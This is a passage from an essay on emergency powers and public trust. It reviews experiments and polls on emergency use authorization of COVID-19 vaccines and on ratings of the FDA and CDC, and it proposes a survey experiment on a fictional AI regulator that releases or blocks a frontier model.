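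Oren Gross thinks that writing emergency powers into law is dangerous, because governments get used to them and apply them to ever smaller threats. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that officials who face a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law, but must admit it openly. The public then decides whether to punish them or to ratify what they did, for instance through legislation that protects them from liability. Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. He enlarged the army without authority from Congress, then told Congress that the step might not have been strictly legal and asked for its approval, which it gave.

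The prospect of punishment is meant to make officials act outside the law only when they are very sure they should, while the law stays as strict as before. But officials rarely admit to breaking the law. The Commerce Department relied on export-control powers, and Lutnick did not claim to be breaking the law for the public good, so there was no admitted violation for anyone to ratify. A frightened public may also approve almost anything afterward if the danger seems to have passed, including measures that did nothing to remove it.

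Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave the decision largely to the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that courts and legislatures should defer to it in an emergency because it has more information and can act faster, and because a judge's mistaken ruling can delay a necessary measure and lead to deaths. They doubt that emergency powers tend to become permanent, since governments have often given them up when the danger passed. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that public opinion and elections restrain presidents more than law does. A president who wants the public to believe an emergency is real therefore has reason to take steps that a dishonest one would avoid, such as appointing members of the other party or letting independent people examine the evidence.

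Their argument is strongest when the government knows more than anyone else, for example because it has intercepted an enemy's messages. Someone with secret intelligence about who was trying to misuse Fable 5 would have had a good reason to act quickly and explain little. But the government had no obvious advantage in knowing what the model could do. Anthropic had built the model, Amazon's researchers had found the bypass, and the government's own technical testers had only a small part in the decision.

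## Experiments on how people respond to emergency authorization

In December 2020 Americans got the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine under an emergency use authorization (EUA), and Europeans got the same vaccine under a conditional marketing authorization. Each decision came 21 days after the application. Vaccination rates in the two places are very weak evidence of which procedure people preferred, because the US and Europe also differed in how many doses they had, who was in power and how frightened people were.

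Researchers get around this problem by asking people about hypothetical vaccines. In a vignette experiment, they write several versions of a short description that differ in one or two details, and a computer randomly picks which version each respondent reads. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent judges a series of hypothetical vaccines whose features are all set at random. Random assignment spreads people who are nervous about vaccines or dislike the government about evenly across the groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to what they read.

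### Procedure and speed

Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues (2022), in *How Does the Vaccine Approval Procedure Affect Covid-19 Vaccination Intentions?*, presented 2,030 adults in Germany with a version of the American and European procedures. They ran the survey from 24 March to 2 April 2021, when about a tenth of Germans had received a first dose. The respondents were 18 to 70 years old and matched the population in age, gender, education and federal state.

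All participants read about the same imaginary vaccine, a single-dose mRNA vaccine with 90 percent efficacy that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Commission had authorized. The descriptions differed only in the authorization procedure and the number of days between application and authorization. The procedure was either an "emergency use authorization" or an "accelerated authorization", the researchers' name for Europe's conditional authorization. About 500 people read each of the four versions.

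| Procedure and duration | Would get vaccinated | Trust in the vaccine | Would pay (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 5 days | 46% | 50% | €22 |
| Emergency, 20 days | 52% | 56% | €26 |
| Accelerated, 20 days | 65% | 68% | €34 |
| Accelerated, 150 days | 60% | 65% | €28 |

The trust column shows the average of three shares: people who agreed that they trusted the vaccine overall, people who agreed that it was safe, and people who agreed that it was effective.

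Both 20-day groups read about decisions made equally fast, so comparing them isolates the effect of the procedure. The accelerated procedure raised the intention to get vaccinated by 13 percentage points and trust in the vaccine by 12. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect on intentions could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 points.

In the two emergency groups, where the standard was low, taking 20 days instead of 5 raised both intentions and trust by 5 to 6 points. This result is less certain, because it is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only after adjustment for respondents' characteristics. The increase in willingness to pay was not significant at all.

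Under the accelerated procedure, going from 20 days to 150 did not significantly raise intentions, and the averages fell slightly. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 1. A large benefit from the extra 130 days is therefore unlikely, at least for people who have just read that the examination is as good as usual.

Comparing the fastest emergency decision with the slowest accelerated one would mix the effect of the type of authorization with the effect of the time taken. Regulators may face that combined choice in practice, however, because a more thorough review usually takes longer.

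The 13-point difference reflects the full descriptions respondents read, not just the word "emergency". The emergency groups read that under this procedure "the benefit in the sense of efficacy does not have to be proven". The accelerated groups read that there were "no quality differences" from a standard procedure in how experts examined efficacy and safety. Both descriptions exaggerate, since the FDA asked for large trials of COVID-19 vaccines and Europe's conditional procedure accepts incomplete data. The emergency text also gives readers good reason to doubt the 90 percent figure stated four sentences earlier, because it tells them that nobody has to prove efficacy.

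The researchers measured the combined effect of a label and a blunt statement of a lower standard. To separate the two, they would have needed a group that read the label without the statement.

They also tested whether trust in the vaccine explained the change in intentions. When they held trust constant statistically, the effect of the procedure shrank by about 82 percent and was no longer significant. I would give this result little weight. Respondents rated their trust in the vaccine and their willingness to take it one after the other, on the same scale, and the answers were so closely correlated that the two questions measure nearly the same thing. In addition, the researchers randomized the procedure but could not randomize trust, so something else could have affected both answers.

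The results were more robust in other respects. About 28 percent of respondents failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully, but the effects were similar among those who passed. The effects also did not vary reliably by sex, age, income or politics. Of 171 tests for differences between kinds of people, 8 were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### What the emergency label costs

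American conjoint experiments found smaller effects. *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,971 adults on 9 July 2020, five months before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the United States. Each respondent saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The vaccines varied in seven ways, including efficacy, severe side effects, country of origin, who recommended them, and whether the FDA had fully approved them or issued an EUA.

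Because the computer set the features independently, vaccines with an EUA were on average as effective, as safe and as often American as fully approved ones. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of an EUA by comparing how often people chose each kind. Respondents chose roughly 38 percent of the EUA vaccines and 41 percent of the approved ones, so an EUA lowered the share chosen by 3 percentage points.

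In a later survey, conducted before the 2020 election, Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021, *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination*) showed 1,096 American adults seven vaccines each, one at a time, and asked whether they would take each one or stay unvaccinated. Emergency use authorization (EUA) lowered willingness to take a vaccine by 7 percentage points, a drop the researchers calculated would amount to about 23 million Americans.

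| Change in the vaccine | Effect in July 2020 (points) | Effect in the later survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| EUA instead of full approval | −3 | −7 |
| 70% efficacy instead of 50% | +7 | +13 |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 | +20 |
| Severe side effects in 1 person per million instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | — |
| Mild side effects in 1 person in 2 instead of 1 in 10 | — | −5 |

In the later survey, an EUA made people less willing to choose a vaccine by about as much as a drop in efficacy from 90 percent to 70 percent. In July, the effect had been about a third as large. Efficacy mattered most in both surveys.

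The negative effect of an EUA more than doubled, and Kreps and colleagues suggest this was because the Trump administration's promises of a very fast rollout had made people more suspicious of emergency authorization. That is plausible, but the later survey also used a different list of features, which might explain the rise. The change in the question does not seem to explain it. In July people mostly compared two vaccines, while in the later survey they compared one vaccine with none. But the July respondents also rated each vaccine separately, which is closer to the later question, and on that measure the negative effect of an EUA was only 2 points.

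The experiments suggest that the emergency authorization label alone makes responses a few points less favorable, and that the drop is considerably larger when people also read that the regulator does not require proof. This interpretation is tentative because the German and American surveys differed in country, date and wording. The German survey also overlapped with the dispute over rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Germany restricted to older people on 30 March 2021. Germans following that news may have paid unusual attention to how a vaccine had been checked.

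In the later American survey, the EUA lowered willingness to be vaccinated by 11 points among people who were surest that vaccines are safe, more than in any other group. It had little effect on those most inclined to believe false claims about COVID-19 treatments, probably partly because people who would refuse every vaccine cannot become less willing when the FDA speeds up authorization. But the result does mean that an emergency label can put off people who usually side with the regulator.

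All these answers are about hypothetical vaccines, and people do not always do what they tell pollsters. Kreps and colleagues point to Israel, where about 75 percent of people had said they would get vaccinated but the first wave of vaccination stalled at around 42 percent. Angerer and colleagues cite German research in which people's answers to vignettes strongly predicted whether they later got vaccinated, and Swedish research in which the same treatment changed intentions and behavior by similar amounts. These findings are compatible, because surveys may overstate how many people will take a vaccine and still get the difference between two vaccines about right, if people overstate their willingness equally for both.

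### What people make of an unapproved product

In June 2009, early in the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Sandra Quinn and colleagues asked 1,543 American adults about a vaccine with only emergency authorization. Fewer than 10 percent said they would take it and 63 percent said they would not, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Most Americans would refuse FDA authorized emergency use swine flu vaccine* (2009). The question described "a new, but not yet approved vaccine". Most respondents thought they were unlikely to catch the disease, so many would probably have turned down an approved vaccine too. Without an approved vaccine for comparison, the results don't show how much of the refusal was due to the vaccine's legal status.

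Across the whole sample, people who were worried about the vaccine were more likely to say they would refuse it. Black respondents were the most likely to say they were worried (62 percent, against 46 percent of white respondents), but white respondents were slightly more likely to say they would refuse.

The federal government had stockpiled adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response and so make a limited supply of vaccine go further. The university reports that officials held off on adding them to the H1N1 vaccines partly because doing so would have required an emergency use authorization. The vaccines went through the FDA's normal process for seasonal flu shots instead.

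In late 2009, the FDA authorized the antiviral drug peramivir for severely ill patients. In 2010, Quinn, Hilyard and colleagues showed 2,079 Americans a fact sheet about the drug and asked whether they would take it (*Public Acceptance of Peramivir During the 2009 H1N1 Influenza Pandemic*, 2015). Forty-eight percent said they probably or definitely would. Seventy-nine percent said they would definitely take it if their doctor recommended it and there was no alternative.

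People respond differently to an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a healthy person's vaccine than to one for a dying patient's last option, although both have the same legal name. They may likewise be more patient with an official who releases an AI model early to stop an attack already under way than with one who does so because an attack might come.

Calling peramivir "experimental" also made both Black and white respondents less willing to take it. The drug was unapproved, so the word isn't false, but it may suggest to patients that doctors would be using them as test subjects. Quinn and colleagues also found that trust in the FDA was important for accepting the drug, but their analysis doesn't show whether authorizing the drug changed trust in the agency.

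Many people do not know what an emergency use authorization (EUA) is. Rains, Aikin and colleagues (2024), in *Public and health care provider attitudes, understanding, and behaviors regarding emergency use*, searched four databases for research published between January 2012 and November 2022 and found 13 studies. These pointed to gaps in understanding among both the public and health care providers. They also pointed to worries about safety and the lack of full approval, which may make people less willing to accept treatment. The reviewers found no research on how companies promote products authorized for emergency use. Several of them studied this in Kelly, Aikin and colleagues (2025), *Content analysis of promotional materials for prescription drugs authorized under emergency use*, but a study of advertisements cannot show how readers react to them.

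Thirteen studies in more than a decade is very few, given that the FDA issued hundreds of these authorizations during the pandemic. If doctors are unsure what "authorized for emergency use" means, most of the public won't know what it means when officials have "terminated export controls" on a model, and their reactions will depend heavily on how someone explains it.

### After the emergency

In *Investigating post-COVID-19 confidence in emergency use authorization vaccines*, Wong, Alias and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 adults in China how COVID-19 vaccination had affected their trust in a future emergency vaccine for a disease such as mpox, a viral infection related to smallpox. They ran the survey in August and September 2024, soon after the World Health Organization declared its second mpox emergency.

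Trust had risen for 61.8 percent of respondents, including 20.3 percent who said it had risen significantly. It had stayed the same for 27.8 percent and fallen for 10.4 percent. About two-thirds (67.9 percent) would take an emergency mpox vaccine, and trust in such vaccines predicted willingness to take one far better than fear of the disease did.

If these answers are right, the first large emergency program made the next one easier, at least in one country, but I would be cautious about that conclusion. The question asked people to compare their current trust with what they remembered from before the pandemic and to say what had caused the change, which few people can do reliably. Those who came through the pandemic well may simply have been expressing approval. The survey company drew the sample from its own database, and nearly 80 percent of respondents were under 36. Most Chinese people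 had been vaccinated after regulators moved the main domestic vaccines from emergency use to conditional approval, so their good experience may owe little to emergency authorization.

More than 80 percent of the same respondents agreed with a statement of concern about the rapid approval process, and about as many were concerned about quality control. Many also feared that emergency vaccines could undermine public trust in vaccines generally. Yet 79 percent thought emergency vaccines were necessary in a pandemic. Many people must therefore have gained trust in these vaccines while still disliking how regulators cleared them.

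### Trust in a product and trust in an agency

Almost every result so far is about whether people trust a vaccine, would take it or would pay for it. Trust in the agency is a separate belief, and it can diverge from people's views of the product.

Suppose an inspector lets residents back into an apartment block the morning after an earthquake and tells them she has had time to check only the stairs. They should be warier of the building than if she had checked all of it, but they have no reason to think less of her, and some will think more of her because she told them. If she had said nothing and the residents later found out, they might reasonably distrust her about the next building too.

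Kreps and colleagues found that an emergency use authorization (EUA) made a vaccine slightly less popular. The label may have worked as intended, since it is meant to warn people that the evidence is thinner than usual, and some people hesitate when warned.

The German respondents may have valued the ordinary procedure because they trusted the regulator to carry it out. All four versions named the EMA, so a preference for one agency over another cannot explain the differences. A respondent who thought the EMA useless would also have had little reason to prefer a vaccine that it had examined more thoroughly. The evidence for this interpretation is mixed. The large effect among Americans who were sure of vaccine safety fits, but Angerer and colleagues found no reliable difference in Germany between people with high and low trust in government or in science.

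Respondents rated their trust in government and in science after reading the vignettes, so their answers are also a rough test of whether the damage extends to that trust. It didn't noticeably do so, as the groups' averages differed by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. However, one paragraph about an imaginary vaccine was unlikely to change what Germans think of their government, and the survey included no question about the EMA.

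Few experiments measure trust in the authority itself, and the medical literature seems to contain none that randomly assigned people to read about an emergency authorization and then asked them about the FDA. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful related study. In its experiments with Americans and Danes, frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Trust in a vaccine and trust in health authorities can therefore move in opposite directions, and a researcher who measured only willingness would have concluded that frankness did harm. However, the experiments tested information about a vaccine's features, not about a regulator that had set its rules aside.

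Other researchers have run experiments that include parts of the missing one. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* randomly gave Americans good news, bad news or no news about how the country had handled the pandemic, then measured their trust in government, among other things. The same design would work with messages about one agency's decision instead of the country's overall performance. *Trust in the Health System and COVID-19 Treatment* studied trust as a cause instead, varying the quality of an imaginary country's health system to see whether trust made people seek treatment.

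American rules let researchers enroll patients in some emergency trials without consent, for example when the patient is unconscious, but the researchers must first consult the community. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) reviews surveys of 42,448 people from 27 such trials. Only 58.4 percent approved of the exception in principle, but 73.0 percent approved of being enrolled themselves and 86.5 percent of including their community. The surveys came from researchers who wanted to run the trials, so the results should be read with some caution. Still, people seem readier to accept a particular exception than the general idea of one. A pollster who asked only whether government should be able to "bypass normal rules" for AI could easily underestimate support for a specific decision.

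### An experiment on an AI regulator

No regulator blocked or withdrew a product in any of the vaccine experiments, so they offer no direct evidence on emergency exceptions that restrict a product, such as the June order against Anthropic. The experiments also measured what people said they would do with a product, but most people affected by a frontier model will never decide whether to use it.

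An experiment that filled these gaps could use a fictional federal agency with legal power over frontier models. All respondents would first read that a new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water utilities. Engineers could use it to repair the flaws and criminals to exploit them, so either releasing or blocking the model would be believable. Each respondent would then read one of four endings.

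| Decision | Ordinary procedure | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The agency completes its 90-day review and clears the model. | The agency clears the model after five days because attacks have begun. |
| Block | The agency hears the developer, then suspends the model. | The agency suspends the model tonight and will hear the developer later. |

In each row of the table, the agency makes the same decision. If people trust the agency less after the five-day clearance than after the 90-day one, wanting the model off the market can't explain the difference, because the model was released both times. The same comparison in the bottom row gives the effect of an exception that restricts a model. Comparing the two effects would show whether people mind more when a regulator skips steps to allow a model's release or to shut one down. A before-and-after poll about the June order could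 not separate opinions of the procedure from opinions of the ban.

The endings would have to mention the attacks in all four cases, or people might react to the bad news instead of the exception. They should also leave out the president's name, since many respondents would answer according to party.

The four questions that William Feldman and colleagues asked Americans about the FDA in 2022 would need little change for this experiment. It should add one question on honesty, one on whether the agency had the right to decide, and one on whether government should regulate AI at all. Researchers should report the score for each question as well as the average.

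The most informative question would be whether respondents trusted the same agency's ordinary reviews. A few screens later, they would read that it had cleared an unrelated medical chatbot after a full ordinary review, and say whether they trusted that decision. If the five-day clearance made people doubt only the model it covered, they treated the exception as information about that model, but if they also doubted the chatbot, the exception had reduced the trust the agency would need for later decisions. None of the vaccine experiments described here followed respondents from one decision to the next in this way.

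Respondents could also learn the outcome. Half would be told that outside experts later confirmed the danger, and half that the experts found it exaggerated. Everyone would then rate the agency again. This would test the assumption, common among politicians, that success excuses a shortcut. It would also show how much an agency's ratings fall when it is wrong in an emergency compared with when it is wrong at its normal pace.

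Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter across a whole country, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each of the four endings. They would need twice as many, or more than 12,500 in all, to detect a difference of that size between the effects of relaxing and restricting exceptions. Angerer and colleagues had about 500 in each group. Interviewing people again a month later to see whether any effect lasts would require recruiting even more people, because some would drop out.

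A fictional agency also has drawbacks, because it has no history and respondents have no grudges against it or loyalty to it. A real body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be more realistic, but most people have probably never heard of it. *Awareness and trust of the FDA and CDC* asked about trust only if people had heard of the agency, then grouped those who were unsure with those who said they did not trust it. This did not change the overall findings for an agency as well known as the FDA, but for an obscure AI office it could count many people who have no opinion as distrusting it.

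Even a well-designed experiment would measure only people's first reaction to a short text. In a real emergency, people would hear about the decision for weeks from journalists, politicians and the companies involved, and they might react differently to a second exception than to the first. Pollsters could track these changes by interviewing the same people before and after a real decision, but they would have to start before anyone knew a decision was coming.

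## Trust in the FDA and CDC before and after the 2020 authorizations

Nobody seems to have followed a fixed group of Americans through 2020 to measure how each emergency authorization affected their trust in the FDA. The evidence comes from polls run for other purposes, some about vaccines and some about how well federal agencies do their jobs. Gallup's series on agencies is the longest, but it has no results between its April 2019 and September 2021 polls for the FDA or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gives health advice but does not clear medicines for sale. Between those polls, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, convalescent plasma and three vaccines, more than 600,000 Americans died of COVID-19, and the presidency changed parties.

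### Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

In March 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump favored. It revoked the authorization 11 weeks later because of reports that the drug was harming patients, according to Route Fifty's *Are Americans Losing Trust in the FDA?*. Recovery, a large British trial, also found that the drug did not help hospitalized patients.

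Polls from those weeks reveal little about trust in the FDA itself. The closest available measure is willingness to take a future COVID-19 vaccine, which the FDA would have to clear. Lin, Tu and Beitsch (2020), in *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines*, reviewed 126 surveys on that question. The highest American figure they found was 72 percent, in early April, days after the hydroxychloroquine authorization. The Pew Research Center also found 72 percent in May, according to Good Morning America (2021). The authorization did not immediately put people off vaccines, though it may have done so later.

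The FDA authorized convalescent plasma on 23 August. This is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from COVID-19, and it contains antibodies against the virus. The agency announced the authorization at a presidential news conference, where Trump called the treatment a "historic breakthrough" and FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 sick people.

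Hahn had misread a Mayo Clinic study, mistaking a relative reduction in deaths for an absolute one. Within seven days, 8.9 percent of patients given plasma rich in antibodies had died, compared with 13.7 percent of those given plasma with few. That is a relative reduction of 35 percent, or about 5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The study also had no comparison group of patients who went without plasma. Hahn corrected the claim the next day.

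Morning Consult's *Over 1 in 4 Adults Say FDA's COVID-19 Decisions Are Politically Influenced* (2020) reports a poll of 2,200 adults conducted from 26 to 28 August, when the error was still in the news. Forty-nine percent said science drove the FDA's decisions on coronavirus treatments and vaccines, 28 percent said political pressure did, and 23 percent had no opinion. Republicans chose science slightly more often than Democrats, by 54 percent to 49 percent.

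Experts were far more alarmed than the public. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later helped survey trust in the FDA, told Morning Consult that the episode was a "low point for the FDA in a generation". Seven former FDA commissioners warned in the Washington Post that political interference was eroding public confidence. Yet 53 percent of the poll's respondents supported the plasma authorization, 30 percent had no opinion, and about 17 percent were opposed. 43 percent did not know whether they would want plasma for themselves or a relative in hospital. Many people had probably not followed the story closely enough for it to change their view of the agency.

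The poll cannot show whether trust had fallen, because no earlier poll included the same question. Its question about who influences FDA decisions is also hard to interpret. Half of respondents thought Trump influenced those decisions at least somewhat, but 57 percent thought the same of the agency's employees, who are supposed to influence them.

Answers to a different question were much more negative. Lin and colleagues cite a poll from the same year in which 82 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans worried that politics would drive a vaccine's approval more than science would. Someone could think that scientists were making the FDA's decisions in August and still worry about what would happen to a vaccine just before an election. Admitting to a worry is also easier than accusing an agency of giving in to pressure.

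### Vaccine intentions before and after December 2020

Pew asked Americans four times whether they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. The figures below come from Good Morning America and Pew Research Center (2021). The last figure includes the 19 percent of adults who had already had a dose.

| Pew survey | Would take a vaccine | Main events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 72% | – |
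| September 2020 | About half | FDA revokes hydroxychloroquine authorization, authorizes plasma |
| November 2020 | 60% | Pfizer and Moderna report trial results; Joe Biden wins the election |
| February 2021 | 69% | FDA authorizes both vaccines; Biden takes office |

In September 2020, 78 percent of respondents thought the greater risk was moving too fast on a vaccine, and 77 percent expected approval before anyone fully understood its safety and effectiveness. Only 21 percent said they would definitely take one, half the share who said so in May.

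The plasma announcement, which came shortly before the September survey, may have added to the decline in willingness, but the decline had begun much earlier. Morning Consult and YouGov asked the same question repeatedly during 2020, and Lin and colleagues found that willingness fell almost in parallel in both series from the spring onward. In Morning Consult's polls, it had reached 48 percent by mid-October.

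Some of the blame may belong to people who warned the public about haste. Prasad and Haslam (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccines*, argue that scientists and journalists spent the summer and fall of 2020 undermining confidence in the FDA's standards. They cite Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist who called emergency authorization a "substandard or lesser" review, and a June opinion article by two University of Pennsylvania physicians who feared that Trump would release a poorly tested vaccine before the election. Their account is not neutral, since Prasad had long criticized these experts and later ran the FDA's vaccine center under the second Trump administration. But the quotations are real, and a warning from a vaccine scientist could well have reached people who had never heard of convalescent plasma.

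The critics had reasons for their warnings. Newspapers cited the hydroxychloroquine and plasma authorizations as grounds for doubting the next one, and Trump kept promising a vaccine by the end of the year or sooner. Prasad and Haslam concede that it is hard to separate scientific doubts about a new technology from distrust of the president promoting it, and the polls do not separate them either. Much of the damage an emergency exception does to public trust may come from what experts say about it afterward. If so, a regulator that loses experts' trust will eventually lose some of the public's trust too.

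Willingness to be vaccinated had recovered by nearly ten points in Pew's November survey, before the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. By the time of the survey, both companies had announced that their vaccines prevented more than 90 percent of symptomatic cases. These results are a likely cause of the rise, since efficacy also mattered more than legal status in the experiments on hypothetical vaccines. Other possible causes are Biden's victory, which may have reassured some Democrats, and the FDA's tightening of its vaccine requirements in the fall.

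Willingness then rose another nine points by February, while both vaccines were available only under emergency authorization. YouGov found a larger rebound among registered voters, from 36–40 percent in early fall to 60 percent in late February. By then, millions of people had seen a relative or neighbor take the vaccine without harm. Any reluctance the emergency label caused was too weak to stop the rise. Trust in the FDA may not have recovered too, since people can trust a vaccine without trusting the agency that authorized it.

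### Full approval in August 2021

The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval on 23 August 2021, which ended its emergency status for people aged 16 and over. The vaccine did not change, so if emergency status had been keeping many people from getting vaccinated, they should have done so after the approval. Earlier that summer, about three in ten unvaccinated adults had told pollsters they would be more likely to take a vaccine if it had full approval. But only about a third of all adults knew that the vaccines had only emergency authorization, so many of those respondents may have been expressing a general worry about safety.

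Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, estimated how many doses Americans would have taken without the approval, based on the American trend in the month before it and the trend in the United Kingdom. They compared this estimate with the number of doses Americans actually took up to 8 September, the day before Biden announced vaccine requirements for federal workers and large employers.

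| Doses after the approval | Actual | Expected without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doses | 13.2 million | 9.8 million | +36% | +17% to +53% |
| First doses | 6.2 million | 7.4 million | −16% | −29% to −5% |
| Doses that completed a course | 6.1 million | 3.4 million | +77% | +51% to +104% |

There were about 1.2 million fewer first doses than expected, despite the 36 percent rise in total doses. People who had been waiting for full approval would have been getting first doses, so the overall rise doesn't show that approval succeeded in persuading them.

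The approval probably caused little of the rise in completed courses. The second dose is due three weeks after the first for Pfizer and four weeks for Moderna, but the study covers only 17 days. Anyone who returned on schedule had therefore taken the first dose before the approval, often in early August when the Delta variant was filling hospitals. The approval could at most have prompted people who were hesitating over their second dose or had forgotten it. Bailey and Wilson suggest something similar and acknowledge that the period was short.

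The Delta surge had frightened many persuadable people into getting vaccinated in the weeks before approval, which may have left fewer to get first doses afterward. Bailey and Wilson also suggest that some people postponed getting a different company's vaccine while they reconsidered. The fall in first doses therefore does not show that approval put people off, but the study also gives no sign that a large group of holdouts was waiting for the FDA to finish its ordinary review.

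KFF (2021), a health research organization, asked people who had taken a COVID-19 vaccine since June 2021 why they had done so. Fifteen percent called full FDA approval a major reason, and 2 percent called it the main one. More people gave as major reasons the rise in Delta cases (39 percent) and wanting to travel or attend events that required vaccination (35 percent). These figures somewhat understate the effect of approval, because some respondents had taken their first dose before it was granted.

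Gallup's *More in U.S. Vaccinated After Delta Surge, FDA Decision* (2021) found that the share of adults who refused a vaccine mainly because they were waiting for full approval or proof of safety fell 4 points, from 5 percent in August to 1 percent in September. The share refusing for any reason fell 3 points, from 23 to 20 percent. Unless the difference is sampling error, some of the people who had been waiting must have found another reason to refuse.

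Full approval also increased vaccination indirectly by making mandates easier to defend, though none of these figures isolates that effect. The Pentagon ordered vaccination for all service members the day after the approval. Some people whom an FDA decision would never have persuaded got vaccinated because their employers required it.

### Gallup's ratings of the two agencies

Gallup asks people to rate the job being done by each agency as excellent, good, only fair or poor. The table gives the share who answered excellent or good. Figures up to 2024 come from Gallup's full results (Gallup, 2024). Later figures come from *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) and from Gallup's reports.

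| Year | CDC | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 61% | 38% |
| 2013 | 60% | 45% |
| 2014 | 50% | 45% |
| 2017 | 66% | 46% |
| 2019 | 64% | 44% |
| 2021 | 40% | 40% |
| 2022 | 41% | 36% |
| 2023 | 41% | 38% |
| 2024 | 40% | 34% |
| 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| 2026 | 26% | 25% |

None of the five polls before 2020 found a majority who thought the FDA was doing a good job. The CDC started with much higher approval but lost most of it in two stages, between 2019 and 2021 and again after 2024.

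The CDC's rating fell to 50 percent in November 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, but was back at 66 percent three years later. It did not recover like this after 2021, staying within a point of 40 percent for four polls in a row even as most people stopped thinking about COVID-19. In David Easton's terms, the Ebola outbreak reduced the CDC's specific support (approval of its performance), while the pandemic seems to have also worn away some of the general goodwill he called diffuse support.

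The parties' ratings of the CDC moved at different times and in opposite directions.

| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | 70% | 61%* |
| 2021 | Biden | 16% | 72%* |
| 2024 | Biden | 19% | 65% |
| 2025 | Trump | 29% | 34% |
| 2026 | Trump | 32% | 20% |

The starred figures, from Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021), leave out independents who lean Democratic. The other figures count independents who lean toward a party with that party. In the few cases where both versions are available, they differ by only a point or two. Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025) gives the Republican figure for 2025.

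People tend to rate federal agencies higher when their own party holds the White House. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) notes similar swings during Trump's first term and after Biden took office. Comparing years with the same president removes that effect. Trump was president in both 2019 and 2026, and between those years the CDC's rating fell by 38 points among Republicans and about 41 among Democrats. The two groups lost confidence at different times and probably for opposite reasons. Republicans' rating of the CDC did not return to its earlier level after their party regained the White House.

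Views of the FDA divided in a similar way. The agency's overall rating fell by only 4 points from 2019 to 2021, but among Democrats it rose from 37 to 62 percent. If Democrats were about three in ten of those polled, their rise would have added about 7 points to the overall rating, so everyone else's rating must have fallen by about 16 points on average. Democrats in Congress had been the loudest critics of the plasma authorization. A year later, Democratic voters rated the FDA more highly than they had before the pandemic, so either they had forgiven the episode or it had never mattered much to them.

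### The health polls of 2026

Polls find more trust in the CDC's advice than approval of its work. Its job rating was 26 percent, but *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50 percent of 2,205 adults trusted its health recommendations "a great deal" or "somewhat". Someone who thinks the CDC does an "only fair" job but somewhat trusts its advice counts against the agency in the first poll and in its favor in the second, so the 26 percent rating does not mean that three-quarters of Americans distrust it. The gap was wider from 2022 to 2024, when only about 40 percent told Gallup that the CDC was doing well, but between 74 and 78 percent trusted its recommendations in polls from Harvard's public health school.

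That trust was still at 77 percent in the spring of 2025, so it fell 27 points in a year. Among Democrats it fell from 92 to 34 percent and among independents from 77 to 47, while among Republicans it rose slightly, from 63 to 67. Trust in the FDA was 53 percent in the 2026 poll. State health departments (66 percent, down from 80) and local ones (70 percent, down from 82) were trusted more than any federal agency, though trust in them also fell. People may be judging state and local officials on their own record, or some of the distrust of federal agencies may have spread to health departments that did nothing to cause it.

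On one of the poll's questions, which comes close to the subject of emergency exceptions, 60 percent agreed that federal health agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes since 2025. This probably reflects a general opinion of the agencies' new leaders more than a specific concern about procedure, because majorities agreed with all seven of the poll's negative statements, on subjects from budget cuts to the wrong priorities, and with none of the seven positive ones.

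Support for requiring childhood vaccines for school hardly changed, going from 79 percent in 2025 to 77 percent in 2026, when it still included majorities in both parties. Many people evidently stopped trusting the CDC's recommendations but still supported one of the best-known policies based on them.

Democrats trusted the CDC more than Republicans did in KFF's poll from early 2026, but Republicans were ahead by 33 points in Harvard's poll two or three months later. In KFF's poll, 55 percent of Democrats trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, down from 64 percent the previous September, and so did about 40 percent of Republicans, BenefitsPRO (2026) reports. The later date of Harvard's poll may explain part of the difference. KFF also asked about vaccine information, while Harvard asked about health recommendations in general. A Republican who likes the new dietary guidelines but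 distrusts vaccines could easily report trusting the CDC in Harvard's poll but not in KFF's.

In January, 56 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in federal agencies such as the CDC and FDA to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules, according to KFF's *Most Aren’t Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026).

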